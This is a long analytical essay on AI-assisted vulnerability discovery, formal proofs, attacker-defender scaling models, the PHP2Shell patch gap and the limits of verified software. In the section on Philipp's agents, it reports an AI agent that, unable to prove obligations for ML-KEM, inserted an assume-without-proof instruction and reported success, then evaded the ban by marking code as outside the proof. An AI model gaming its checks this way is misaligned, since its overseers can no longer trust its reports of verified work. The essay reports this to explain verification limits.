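| GPT-5.2, January 2026 | – | Proved a safe design of its own; found the flaw in the original once asked for a counterexample |
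| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Missed the flaw | Found it while attempting a proof |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March | Missed it and reported bugs that did not exist | Found it by reading an old proof of a different design |
| GPT-5.4, March | Found it | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June | Found it | – |

Older models from OpenAI and Anthropic needed the help of proofs to find what the newer models could find by reading. Category Labs warns that the sample is small and that the newer models may have seen the old proofs in their training data.

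A third flaw got into the program after the engineers had proved the design. Monad executes transactions in parallel, each on the assumption that earlier ones won't change the balances it depends on. The program then checks these assumptions and repeats any transaction whose assumption was wrong. A new feature had changed how code must record the assumptions. Other developers were writing the reserve check at the same time, and it didn't follow the new rule, so it could approve a transaction based on an outdated balance. One computer on the test network crashed, and the engineers fixed the bug long before the public launch. A proof that the C++ code matched the design would have exposed the bug, but they hadn't yet written one.

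Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't find this bug in repeated trials with the code and the design document. The engineers then gave it a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch, but the one it produced was bogus. When they asked for a counterexample in the same conversation, it found the bug.

Category Labs says this happens often. An agent asked to prove a false claim may spend days without making progress, but finds a counterexample at once when asked for one. The engineers now write the specification, ask for counterexamples, and repair the design until the agent finds no more. Only then do they attempt a proof.

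The useful part of a failed proof was often the exact statement to be proved rather than the proof attempt. Anyone who understood Monad's design could write the same statement about fees and ask a model to break it. The proof work later led to a simpler version of the reserve rule, with definitions and proofs less than half as long, which only the developers could use. They haven't adopted it, because the idea came after the audits for the launch.

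Sometimes attempting a step-by-step proof exposes a bug. Engineers at Category Labs found one when they tried to prove a function correct. The function read two neighboring 32-byte slots of memory through a pointer to the first. It might pass every test because the slots are adjacent, but C++ forbids reading the second slot this way and lets the compiler assume that it never happens. Category Labs reproduced the problem in a short program that changed a value from 123 to 0 and then reported that it was still 123. Opus 4.8 missed the error in the original function, even though the engineers had asked it to look for errors of this kind, but it found one in another function that they hadn't proved correct.

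A company committed to proofs selected these cases because proofs or specifications had exposed the bugs, so they don't show how many bugs proofs would miss that an ordinary review would find. The fee proof also assumes seven properties of how Monad executes transactions, and the part of the program that decides which transactions to accept is still unproved.

### Twenty-one known bugs

Anthropic ran a more systematic test, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reported in December. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that the software's developers had disclosed between 2016 and 2026 in the database SQLite, an image library and two compression libraries. A logic bug makes a program break a rule it should follow, often without crashing.

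Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before each repair and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs per bug. An automatic grader ran each input on both the old and repaired versions. If the results differed, the input had triggered the bug. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the program was supposed to follow.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
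|---|---|---|
| Code review by an AI agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution (analyzing many inputs at once as formulas) | 0 | 13, of which the analysis tool confirmed 2 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 0 | 1 |

In an informal correctness proof, the model argues that the code obeys a rule but doesn't submit the argument to a proof checker. A step it can't justify may point to a bug. The only machine-checkable output in this test is the input that triggers the bug, which an attacker would want even though the model found it with a defender's method.

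With only 21 bugs, the gaps between the two methods (8 against 11, and 21 against 20) are too small to rank them, but knowing the rule made a large difference for both. This should help owners, who are more likely than outsiders to know what their program is supposed to do. The test probably overstates their advantage, because the researchers gave the model the exact rule that each bug broke, which they knew from the repair. Owners would have to write down all the rules that matter, including those nobody has thought of yet. Attackers can sometimes learn a rule too, by reading a published repair before everyone has installed it.

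The grader could compare the program with a repaired version, which neither attackers nor defenders have for a new bug. Without one, somebody has to decide whether the developers intended the rule that the model inferred. In an earlier project, Anthropic had an agent infer properties of code and test them. Three experts reviewed its most important findings, at an average of an hour per bug, and the researchers dropped every finding that any of the three doubted. Developers can often decide this quickly because they know what they intended, while an attacker only needs to know whether the odd behavior is useful.

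The blind results also depend partly on whether the models remember the bugs. In the review trials without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. When asked about the bugs without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 bugs disclosed through 2024, and at most 1 of the 11 newer ones. Of the 9 bugs that no model recognized, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found 1 and Mythos 5.2 found 5. The models have clearly improved, but this fairer comparison covers only 9 bugs.

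The researchers also looked for unknown bugs in current software. Code review found a flaw in macOS that could give a local user full control of the computer, and another that could let Caliptra, a security component for chips, run unverified firmware. Most of the bugs found through informal proofs were in programs that check other programs. More than 100 were in the Linux eBPF verifier, which examines small programs before they run inside the kernel, much as Necula and Lee's validator examined packet filters. Several dozen were in the Rust compiler. One of these let the compiler accept a program that used memory after releasing it, even though the program used only the part of the language that is supposed to prevent this.

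Many defenders rely on these two tools to reject dangerous code automatically. By the time Anthropic published its report, the Linux maintainers had fixed the eBPF bug it describes, and the Rust maintainers were still working on the Rust one.

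## Finding and patching bugs when both sides have AI

Anyone with a similar model could have found the flaws in the eBPF verifier and the Rust compiler before Anthropic's researchers did. On the broad reading of the claim, defenders could gain more than attackers even with very few proofs, if they usually found and fixed such flaws first. Whether they can do so depends on how many flaws each side finds and how soon the repairs reach the machines that need them.

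### A working exploit as a bug report

Software maintainers spend much of their time on bug reports that don't lead to a fix. PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, has a small security team that published 15 vulnerabilities between July and October 2026. In the same period, the team also handled more than 100 reports that were invalid or duplicates, or that it couldn't reproduce, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) ("Are PHP's serious vulnerabilities only the beginning?").

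An example that triggers the flaw saves much of this effort, because the maintainer can run it. In the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), an engineer describes generating such examples for other people's PHP packages. Each package's maintainers then decided whether the finding was a security problem, an ordinary bug or a mistake.

An input that triggers a flaw can also test the repair. DARPA used this test in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered AI systems that had to find flaws planted in real open-source programs, supply an input that triggered each one, and write a patch. The organizers accepted a patch if the input no longer triggered the flaw and the program still passed its ordinary tests. Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found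 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11.

A patch can pass that test without fixing the bug. In the message routine, a patch that rejects only the length 65,534 blocks an attack with that length and passes every ordinary test, but a length of 65,535 still overflows the buffer.

### How the balance scales

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how the offense-defense balance changes when both sides invest more in a conflict. For software flaws, a model simple enough to work by hand gives the answer. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *p*, and neither search affects the other. The defender immediately repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. The attacker finds a flaw with probability *p*, and the defender misses it with probability *1 − p*, so the attacker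 can expect to hold this many usable flaws:

*N · p · (1 − p)*

For a program with 100 flaws, the model gives:

| *p* | Attacker finds | Defender finds the same flaw | Attacker alone holds | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 81 | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 98 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 10% |

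While both sides search poorly, the defender rarely finds the bugs the attacker has found, so better tools add to the attacker's stock of bugs the defender has missed. Once *p* passes one half, the defender finds most of the attacker's bugs, and the stock shrinks as tools improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. If AI raises *p* for everyone, the model predicts that defenders will be worse off before they are better off. Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, expects much the same. Sundararajan, who works on formal verification at IIT Delhi, quotes Clinton's October 22, 2026 warning that things will get "a lot worse before they get better" and that defenders have to hold on for about 18 months.

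The last column is less encouraging than the one before it. An attacker often needs only one flaw, and even when both sides find 99 flaws in 100, the attacker more often than not finds one that the defender missed. The chance of that drops to about 10 percent only when both sides find 999 in 1,000.

Nobody knows where on this curve a real program lies, because nobody knows how many flaws it has. Two independent searches would give an estimate. If two teams each find 50 flaws and 25 of them are the same, each team has apparently found half of the flaws, so the total is about 100. But two teams that use the same AI model will tend to find the same flaws. The large overlap then makes it look as if few flaws remain, when both teams may have missed the same hard ones.

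### Finite bugs or a spending race

Mozilla argued in 2026 that defects are finite, so defenders can now expect to find them all. The technology writer Drew Breunig instead sees security as a spending race, in which a system's owner has to spend more on finding exploits than attackers will.

The two views can be compared in one model in which spending more on searching raises the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose each $1,000 spent gives a 10 percent chance of finding any particular remaining flaw. A defender who spends $50,000 on a program with 100 flaws leaves, on average, about half a flaw. An attacker can then find no more than that on average, whatever the budget, so the defender's advantage is permanent.

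Now suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are much harder to find, so that spending $1,000 gives only a 0.1 percent chance of finding each one. The defender's $50,000 still removes the easy flaws but leaves about 48 hard ones. An attacker who also spends $50,000 can expect to find two or three of those, and one who spends $1 million can expect to find about 30. Mozilla's hope fits a program whose flaws are all about equally hard to find, while Breunig's race fits one with many flaws that are much harder to find than the rest.

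Mozilla's own results don't yet show whether Mozilla or Breunig is right. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. The earlier search had evidently come nowhere near finding them all. If a stronger successor finds only a handful more in Firefox, that will support Mozilla, while a few hundred more would support Breunig. New versions also add new code, so *N* can rise as well as fall.

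### When repairs arrive late

The model so far assumes that the defender repairs each flaw at once. In practice a patch gap separates the discovery of a flaw from its repair on the machines that have it. Let *r* be the share of the defender's finds that a given machine no longer has when the attacker arrives. The attacker can now use a flaw if the defender missed it or if the repair hasn't reached that machine:

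*N · p · (1 − p · r)*

Again for 100 flaws, the attacker can use:

| Share of finds repaired on the machine (*r*) | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 25 | 1 |
| 90 percent | 9.1 | 27.5 | 10.8 |
| Half | 9.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 10 percent | 9.9 | 47.5 | 89.2 |

Slow repair matters little when both sides search poorly, because the defender has found few flaws to repair, but it matters much more when they search well. If fewer than half of the repairs reach the machine in time, the number of usable flaws never falls as both sides get better at searching. The late advantage that defenders had in the original model then disappears, and every improvement in bug-finding helps the attacker.

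Even this formula is too favorable to the defender, because attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was. AI can turn some patches into working exploits within half an hour. If attackers learn about every flaw that the defender repairs, they can use 50 flaws instead of 37.5 at *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.5.

Attackers and defenders may also use the same models and so find the same flaws, just as eleven people found and reported the same flaw in an online shop. This overlap helps the defender if repairs are prompt, because an attacker who finds only the flaws the defender found has none left to use, but it helps little if repairs are slow. At *p* = 0.5, identical searches leave the attacker with no usable flaws if every repair is in place, and with 45 if only a tenth of them are.

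Andrew Lohn reached a similar conclusion about repairs before these systems existed. In a 2022 study for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, he and Krystal Jackson modeled several ways automation could change attack and defense. They found that advances in discovering vulnerabilities could help attackers more than defenders, and that automating exploits helped attackers more than automating patches helped defenders. Installing existing patches faster could matter more than either.

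### Project Glasswing's figures

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. CNA reported in October that these partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added another 5,500 by October. Over 33,000 of the combined total now carry a rating of high or critical.

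All of these figures come from companies. The partners' total is based on a survey of only some of them, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's estimate that the true impact is at least five times higher. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, has called the publicity around Mythos excessive. Sundararajan points out that AI companies have a commercial interest here because they can sell tools for both attack and defense.

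By May 22, 2026, six security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of the findings from the open-source work that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real vulnerabilities and 1,094 (62.4 percent) to be as serious as the model had rated them. So the model's findings were usually real but often less serious than it had rated them. Anthropic pays these firms, and their count of real vulnerabilities includes some that maintainers may decline to fix because attackers can't normally reach the code.

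Repairs lagged far behind. The table combines Anthropic's count in May with the one that Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard in November:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the count includes | Flaws rated serious | Flaws of every severity |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 (14 percent) | 629 (12 percent) |

The two columns count different things, so they don't show that repair has slowed. The totals for both dates include recent reports that maintainers had little time to act on. By November, 3,225 of the reports had gone to maintainers without outside review, some at the maintainers' own request, and these may include false alarms. Anthropic also misses some repairs that maintainers release without announcing them. Still, both shares are far below one half, and they only count repairs that maintainers have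 published, which users must then install.

Anthropic says patching is now limited by the number of people available to confirm flaws, report them and write fixes. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Companies repaired their own code much faster because they didn't have to persuade a volunteer or coordinate a date for publishing the details. Business customers used Anthropic's scanning tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its release. In the AI Cyber Challenge, where there were no maintainers or users to wait for, the systems repaired about 80 percent of the planted flaws they found.

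The dashboard lets others check part of Anthropic's work later. For each open-source finding that it has reported or plans to report, the company publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of an exploit could. The list has 7,349 entries, so it can't cover all of the partners' 129,000 finds.

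### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, two PHP flaws, together named PHP2Shell, became a public test of the patch gap. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that when a PHP program runs out of memory, PHP stops what it is doing and jumps straight to its cleanup code. If PHP was partway through building a piece of data, the cleanup code treats the unfinished piece as complete. An attacker who arranges the right leftover bytes can make the cleanup code run his own instructions. In the other flaw, data from one request remains after PHP has released its memory, and a later request uses it.

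The accounts in @IT, Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* and OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026) ("Hidden for more than a decade in the language that powers 70%") give this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the out-of-memory problem. Nobody knows a way to attack it, and work on a repair stalls. |
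| August 1, 2026 | Ryan Austin of the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's models, finds several ways to attack it. |
| August 11 | Calif reports the flaw. OpenAI independently reports the same cause on the same day. |
| August 14–15 | Calif sends a working exploit, and PHP's developers confirm it the next day. |
| August 24 | The security firm Wiz, also using AI, reports what it had found independently on August 19. |
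| October 17 | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempted attack. |
| October 20 | Details leak on the forum Hacker News and elsewhere. |
| October 21 | PHP releases the patches a day earlier than planned. |

The working exploit helped the defenders first. PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem for two years but had put more obvious ones ahead of it because they knew of no way to exploit it. Several possible fixes risked breaking existing programs or third-party extensions, or letting attackers shut a site down, and the developers couldn't agree on one. Once Calif showed how to exploit the problem, fixing it became their top priority. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Wiz researcher Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that the bug had gone unfixed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one".

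Even with that priority, 67 days passed between confirming the exploit and releasing the patches. The flaws stayed secret for almost all of that time. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a self-employed consultant posted the flaws' identifiers on Hacker News because a contact had told him there was no embargo. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. The security firm Chainguard released repaired software more than six hours early, which let attackers compare it with the old version.

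Attackers were ready before the planned announcement. Amazon saw several different exploits about 12 hours ahead of it. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the 10 hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. It is still unclear how whoever made the October 17 attempt knew of the flaws, or whether the attempt could have worked.

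Owners were slower to install the patches. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that nearly a week after the patches came out, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 11.2 million PHP services announcing a repaired version and 32.5 million announcing an unrepaired one. Owners upgraded roughly 4.3 million services on each of the first two full days, but the daily figure had fallen to about 346,000 by the following Monday. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) ("PHP's serious flaw PHP2Shell: 29 million of 46 million machines still vulnerable") reports that about 29 million of 46 million servers were still vulnerable after two weeks. The counts are rough because some Linux distributions repair PHP without changing its version number, so Censys counts some safe servers as vulnerable, and because around 60 million services don't announce a version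 at all.

The PHP flaw did not cause a disaster in its first weeks, although the model predicts one when a flaw is known, exploits are public and most machines are unpatched. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports only a handful of confirmed break-ins about three weeks after the patch, though experts in the article expect that more may come to light. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported on October 30 that attackers had not broken into any WordPress site, even though WordPress runs on PHP and Calif says it had taken over a copy in its tests.

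Howard Hughes of the security firm LRQA explains that an exploit that works in the laboratory can fail on the internet because servers differ in their builds and settings. An attacker needs to know how the target's build of PHP arranges its memory, and can't easily learn that from outside without crashing the program. Christiaan Beek of the security firm Rapid7 says that many of the published exploits came from people who had AI write them and lacked the expertise to make them work. Kaspersky, another security firm, found that attackers had picked out only 240 promising targets from about 19,000 devices.

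The confirmed victims were mostly Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose owners had left the management pages open to the internet. On October 26, the security firm Dream reported that attackers had compromised 25 firewalls and management servers, combining PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to gain full control and steal passwords and private keys. These devices were running particular versions of Palo Alto's software, which may be why the attack worked on them. A manufacturer ships the same build to many customers, so an exploit that works on one device should work on the others, whereas websites run many different builds of PHP.

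So the model leaves out the chance that an exploit for a known flaw works on a given machine. That chance was apparently small for PHP2Shell on an ordinary web server, but defenders can't count on it being small for the next flaw. Better AI could also raise it by fitting an exploit to each target's build.

The episode hasn't settled whether bugs will run out. Jake Williams of Hunter Strategy expects more long-lived flaws to surface but told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit." Within two days of the patches, PHP's developers had published another flaw that lets attackers run code under particular settings. Blaze Media's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026) reports that Depthfirst used AI to find another, phpAfterShell, in November. The article also quotes researcher Jerry Gamblin's count of published vulnerabilities in all software,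 which took 18 and a half years to reach its first 100,000 and grew by 100,000 in 322 days of 2026. That count includes trivial flaws and depends on how eagerly people report them, but it shows no sign yet of a shrinking supply.

### Who can make the repair

In a 2025 paper, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone accept that some well-equipped companies may one day formally verify their software. But they argue that most organizations are "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches late. If breaking into a small firm costs more than an attacker could earn from it, the firm may reasonably spend little on security. AI makes each attack cheaper, so firms that were never worth attacking become targets. It also lets attackers produce exploits sooner, so catching up with today's best defenders would no longer be enough.

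PHP shows how large this group is. According to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*, about 24 million of the 43 million services that announced their version ran PHP 8.1 or older. The PHP project no longer publishes ready-made releases of those versions, though it did publish source code fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 that owners could build themselves. Only about 8.8 million of the vulnerable services could simply have moved to a ready-made new version. The most common version was 7.4.33, with over 6.7 million services. An old website may depend on features that newer versions have dropped, and its developer may no longer be available to update it.

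Other owners can't install the repair themselves, because PHP also runs inside firewalls, routers and industrial equipment as part of the maker's own software. The maker has to adapt the patch, test it and release an update, and a factory may then have to schedule a shutdown to install it. IlSoftware.it's *Hai aggiornato PHP?* (2026) ("Have you updated PHP?") cites a list kept by the Dutch cybersecurity authority. By November 4 the list covered 948 products that might be affected, of which the authority had classed 215 as vulnerable and 185 as already repaired. Hal Pomeranz, a computer forensics expert quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), expects that many such installations "will never be patched."

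Few people are available to write the fixes, too. The PHP Foundation's only full-time employee is its executive director, and its 14 contractors are mostly part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). The foundation called the two-year delay a "structural failure" and plans to let its developers settle disputes by majority vote. That change costs little money and addresses the cause of the delay more directly than another AI model would.

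Some AI companies try to help defenders by restricting access to their strongest models. In May 2026 Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release models like Mythos to everyone. In October it reorganized access into three tiers. Security teams, open-source maintainers, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the Defense tier. The Red Team tier lets organizations run authorized break-in tests. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids, and the US government helps vet the group's members.

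In the model, restricted access gives the defender a higher chance of finding each flaw than the attacker, but this head start helps only to the extent that the defender repairs flaws before it ends. If the defender finds 90 flaws in 100, the attacker finds 10, and the defender repairs all its finds at once, the attacker can use one flaw. If the defender repairs only 12 percent of its finds, the attacker can use about 9. Once attackers get an equally strong AI model, they find 90 flaws too and, at the same repair rate, can use about 80.

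Nobody knows how long such a head start lasts. Anthropic expected models of similar skill to become widely available soon. Austin says he found PHP2Shell with models and tools that others could also get, though he cautions that no model finds every bug when given simple instructions. Trailing-edge organizations rarely have anyone who could apply for these programs or use the results. They benefit mainly through their suppliers' updates, and only if they install them.

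### What proofs change

Proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind takes that kind out of Breunig's race, because the owner no longer has to guess how much the attacker will spend or how many hard cases remain. Suppose that 70 of a program's 100 flaws are memory errors, in line with the common estimate for software vulnerabilities, and that the owner proves the program memory-safe, repairing it wherever the proof fails. The attacker can then expect to hold 7.5 flaws at *p* = 0.5 instead of 25. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the attacker will have no memory errors to exploit, however much they spend. They will presumably spend more on the remaining 30 flaws.

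Proofs also reduce the number of emergency patches. When flaws are found one at a time, each needs its own report, patch, announcement and installation, and each announcement starts another race between owners installing the patch and attackers exploiting the flaw. An owner who installs a build proven memory-safe avoids later races over memory errors in that program until its code changes and someone must renew the proof.

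Both PHP2Shell flaws are errors of this kind. A specification could have read:

*No request, even one that exhausts the available memory, makes PHP use data that it has not finished building or has already released.*

An attempt to prove this would have failed at the cleanup code. But a developer had already noticed the problem there in 2024, without a proof. Disagreement about how to change the code without breaking extensions held up the repair. A failed proof might have shown that the problem was real, but it wouldn't have settled that disagreement, and the developers acted only when somebody showed them an attack. A proof of the finished repair would have been more useful, because it would have shown whether they had closed every route, including the ones that Wiz and OpenAI kept reporting after Calif.

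A memory-safe PHP would also leave other kinds of attack open. In phpAfterShell, an interrupted update leaves a session file with a mix of old and new data, and PHP then loads what the attacker put there. To rule that out, someone would have had to write a short, separate specification that a session file always holds either the complete old data or the complete new data.

Slow adoption limits all of this. Claude has written proofs about 123 libraries, which is a start, but a proof about a new build doesn't protect a server that still runs PHP 7.4. By the end of October, most owners of vulnerable PHP servers had not installed a patch, even though it was free.

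## Errors in the parts a proof takes for granted

An owner who installs a proven build still relies on things that nobody has proved. The specification may omit something that matters, the code that passes data to the program may corrupt that data, and the checker may accept a proof that is wrong. Researchers have found errors in all three, and since 2026 AI has helped them find more.

### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

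For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research programs that keep copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives when one fails. The protocols for doing this are notoriously hard to implement, and the developers had proved that their programs implement them correctly.

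The team found 16 bugs, but none in a protocol. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs had evidently worked where they applied. The bugs were in what surrounded the proved code:

| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting code, which passes data between the proved program and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that every request arrives in one piece and crashed when one didn't. |
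| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the server to carry out the same request twice. |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could report that an incorrect program had passed. |

Bugs in connecting code arise when a proof assumes something about the outside world that isn't true. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the program sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. When an update was lost, users of the receiving computer never saw it.

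Most of the connecting-code bugs made servers crash or hang, which helps an attacker who wants to shut a service down. One bug in Verdi let attackers do more, by inserting extra commands. The connecting code treated all spaces and line breaks as separators between commands, including those in a user's own text. A user could put a line break and a second command inside the name of an item, and the server ran both. It then sent two replies where the user's program expected one, so each later request got the reply to an earlier one. The proof could not prevent this, because the proved part correctly carried out the commands it received.

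Another crash came from the verified code itself. The proof treated memory as unlimited, but one function ran out of stack memory when a computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

Connecting code is easier to check than the rest of the trusted base because it usually has only a few hundred lines, while an operating system has millions. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests that imitate a bad network and a failing disk, along with tests for specifications and verification tools. Together these detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Developers can also prove more of the connecting code correct. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems, and the team found no connecting-code bugs in it. But the team studied only three research prototypes and didn't look for bugs in compilers or operating systems.

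### Proofs of the wrong statement

To show that IronFleet's specification was too weak, the researchers changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. An attacker who could record and resend a request to "pay Bob $100" might then get Bob paid twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, that their definition of correctness didn't require discarding duplicates, and that an application could do this itself. They added a comment to the code explaining this. The danger is therefore greatest for someone who builds a payment service on IronFleet without reading the comment.

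The seven-line change also suggests a way to test specifications. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables parts of a program and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement.

The most famous case of a proof that left something out concerns Wi-Fi. When a device joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, the two sides agree on a fresh encryption key in an exchange of four messages. Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, notes that researchers had proved this handshake secure and that nobody had found a weakness in it for 14 years. In October 2017, he and Frank Piessens published an attack called KRACK:

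1. The device receives the third message, installs the key and sends the fourth message as confirmation.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
3. The device installs the same key again and resets its packet counter to the beginning.
4. The device encrypts new packets with counter values that it has already used.

The cipher combines the key and the counter value into a stream of bits, then flips each message bit where the stream has a 1. If the stream is 0110, the message 1010 becomes 1100, and a second message, 0011, encrypted with the same stream becomes 0101. An attacker who compares the two encrypted packets sees that they differ in the first and last bits. The original messages differ in the same places, because the same stream was applied to both. If the attacker can guess the first message, perhaps because it is a standard greeting,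 flipping its first and last bits gives the second.

In the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi, the attacker never learns the key, so what researchers had proved about the handshake remained true. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green asked how the attack had worked despite the proof. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* points out that researchers had verified only portions of the protocol. The proof covered how devices agree on a key, but the attack depended on how often a device installs that key and what the encryption does next.

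Researchers later spent about 12 person-months building a model of WPA2 that included both the handshake and the encryption and let the attacker exploit repeated counter values. The model reproduced the KRACK attacks on unpatched WPA2, and the researchers proved that in the patched version the keys protecting each device's traffic were safe from a much larger class of attacks.

### What Philipp's agents built and what the proofs missed

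The AI agents that Philipp supervised wrote specifications as well as code and proofs, so they could make both kinds of mistake. They used the Codex and Claude Code programming tools, first with GPT-5.5 and later with Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp switched mainly to save money and noticed no change in quality. He chose between alternatives and gave strategic hints, but wrote no code or proofs himself.

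The collection has 77,700 lines of code. It includes standard ciphers and hash functions, several encryption and signature schemes designed to withstand quantum computers, and the software for secure web connections, virtual private networks and remote login. One result is a chat client that runs without an ordinary operating system. The only part a human programmed was a data structure called a hash map.

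The total of 49,280 proved obligations covers guarantees of very different strength. For the hash functions, the AES cipher, one key-exchange method and a few other parts, the tool proved that the code computes the right result. For all the quantum-resistant schemes and the communication protocols, it proved mainly that the code doesn't overflow a number, reach outside its memory or read data that nobody has set. Two programs passed every obligation and were still wrong:

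| Program | Error | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM, a quantum-resistant encryption scheme | The code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest key size. | Official test examples for the larger sizes |
| SSH, the remote login protocol | The code combined two of the ingredients of each key in the wrong order. | The first encrypted packet exchanged with OpenSSH, an independent program |

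The SSH error was hard to notice because the login doesn't depend on the order and appeared to succeed. Nobody had specified the order, so no proof obligation covered it.

Proofs that code computes the right results don't cover timing leaks, so Philipp added timing tests that the code had to pass. The agents could meet this requirement because the tests gave them feedback.

An agent also got past a check by changing what was checked. When it couldn't prove some obligations for the quantum-resistant scheme ML-KEM, it inserted an instruction that makes the tool assume a statement without proof, then reported success. Philipp noticed this during review and banned the instruction. The agent then began marking pieces of code as outside the proof. Banning this marking completely would have been impractical because some code, such as the part that opens network connections, has to stay outside.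 Philipp still relies on written rules and human review to control it. A script could at least list every assumption and excluded piece of code, so that the reviewer would be less likely to miss one.

Philipp's claim of a 20- to 40-fold saving comes from a single comparison. FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program with the same level of proof.

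He suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications, so that an agent can't misread the prose. Another idea is to have several agents implement the same standard independently and compare the results. That would catch a slip like the SSH error if only one agent made it, but agents built on the same model might misread the standard in the same way.

Software can find some specification errors too. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the requirement "the balance minus the payment is at least 0" would be met even by a payment larger than the balance. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes tools that search Lean statements for problems like this, including division by zero. On one collection of problems, the tools produced 427 warnings. A language model that read the surrounding code reduced the list to 277 without losing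 any confirmed error, but people still had to examine those. The tools find statements that are suspicious in themselves, so they wouldn't detect that a specification omits the order of two ingredients.

### A dispute over verified cryptographic libraries

Cryptographic code has been one of the main successes of formal verification. Philipp mentions that Apple found a defect when it verified its own implementations of two quantum-resistant schemes. But in 2026, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software publicly reported a series of flaws in libraries from Cryspen, the company that maintains the translation tool Hax.

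*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in two of these libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of them, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a counter could overflow and repeat old values, the same danger as in KRACK. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, such as a wrong constant, a missing step and a false proof.

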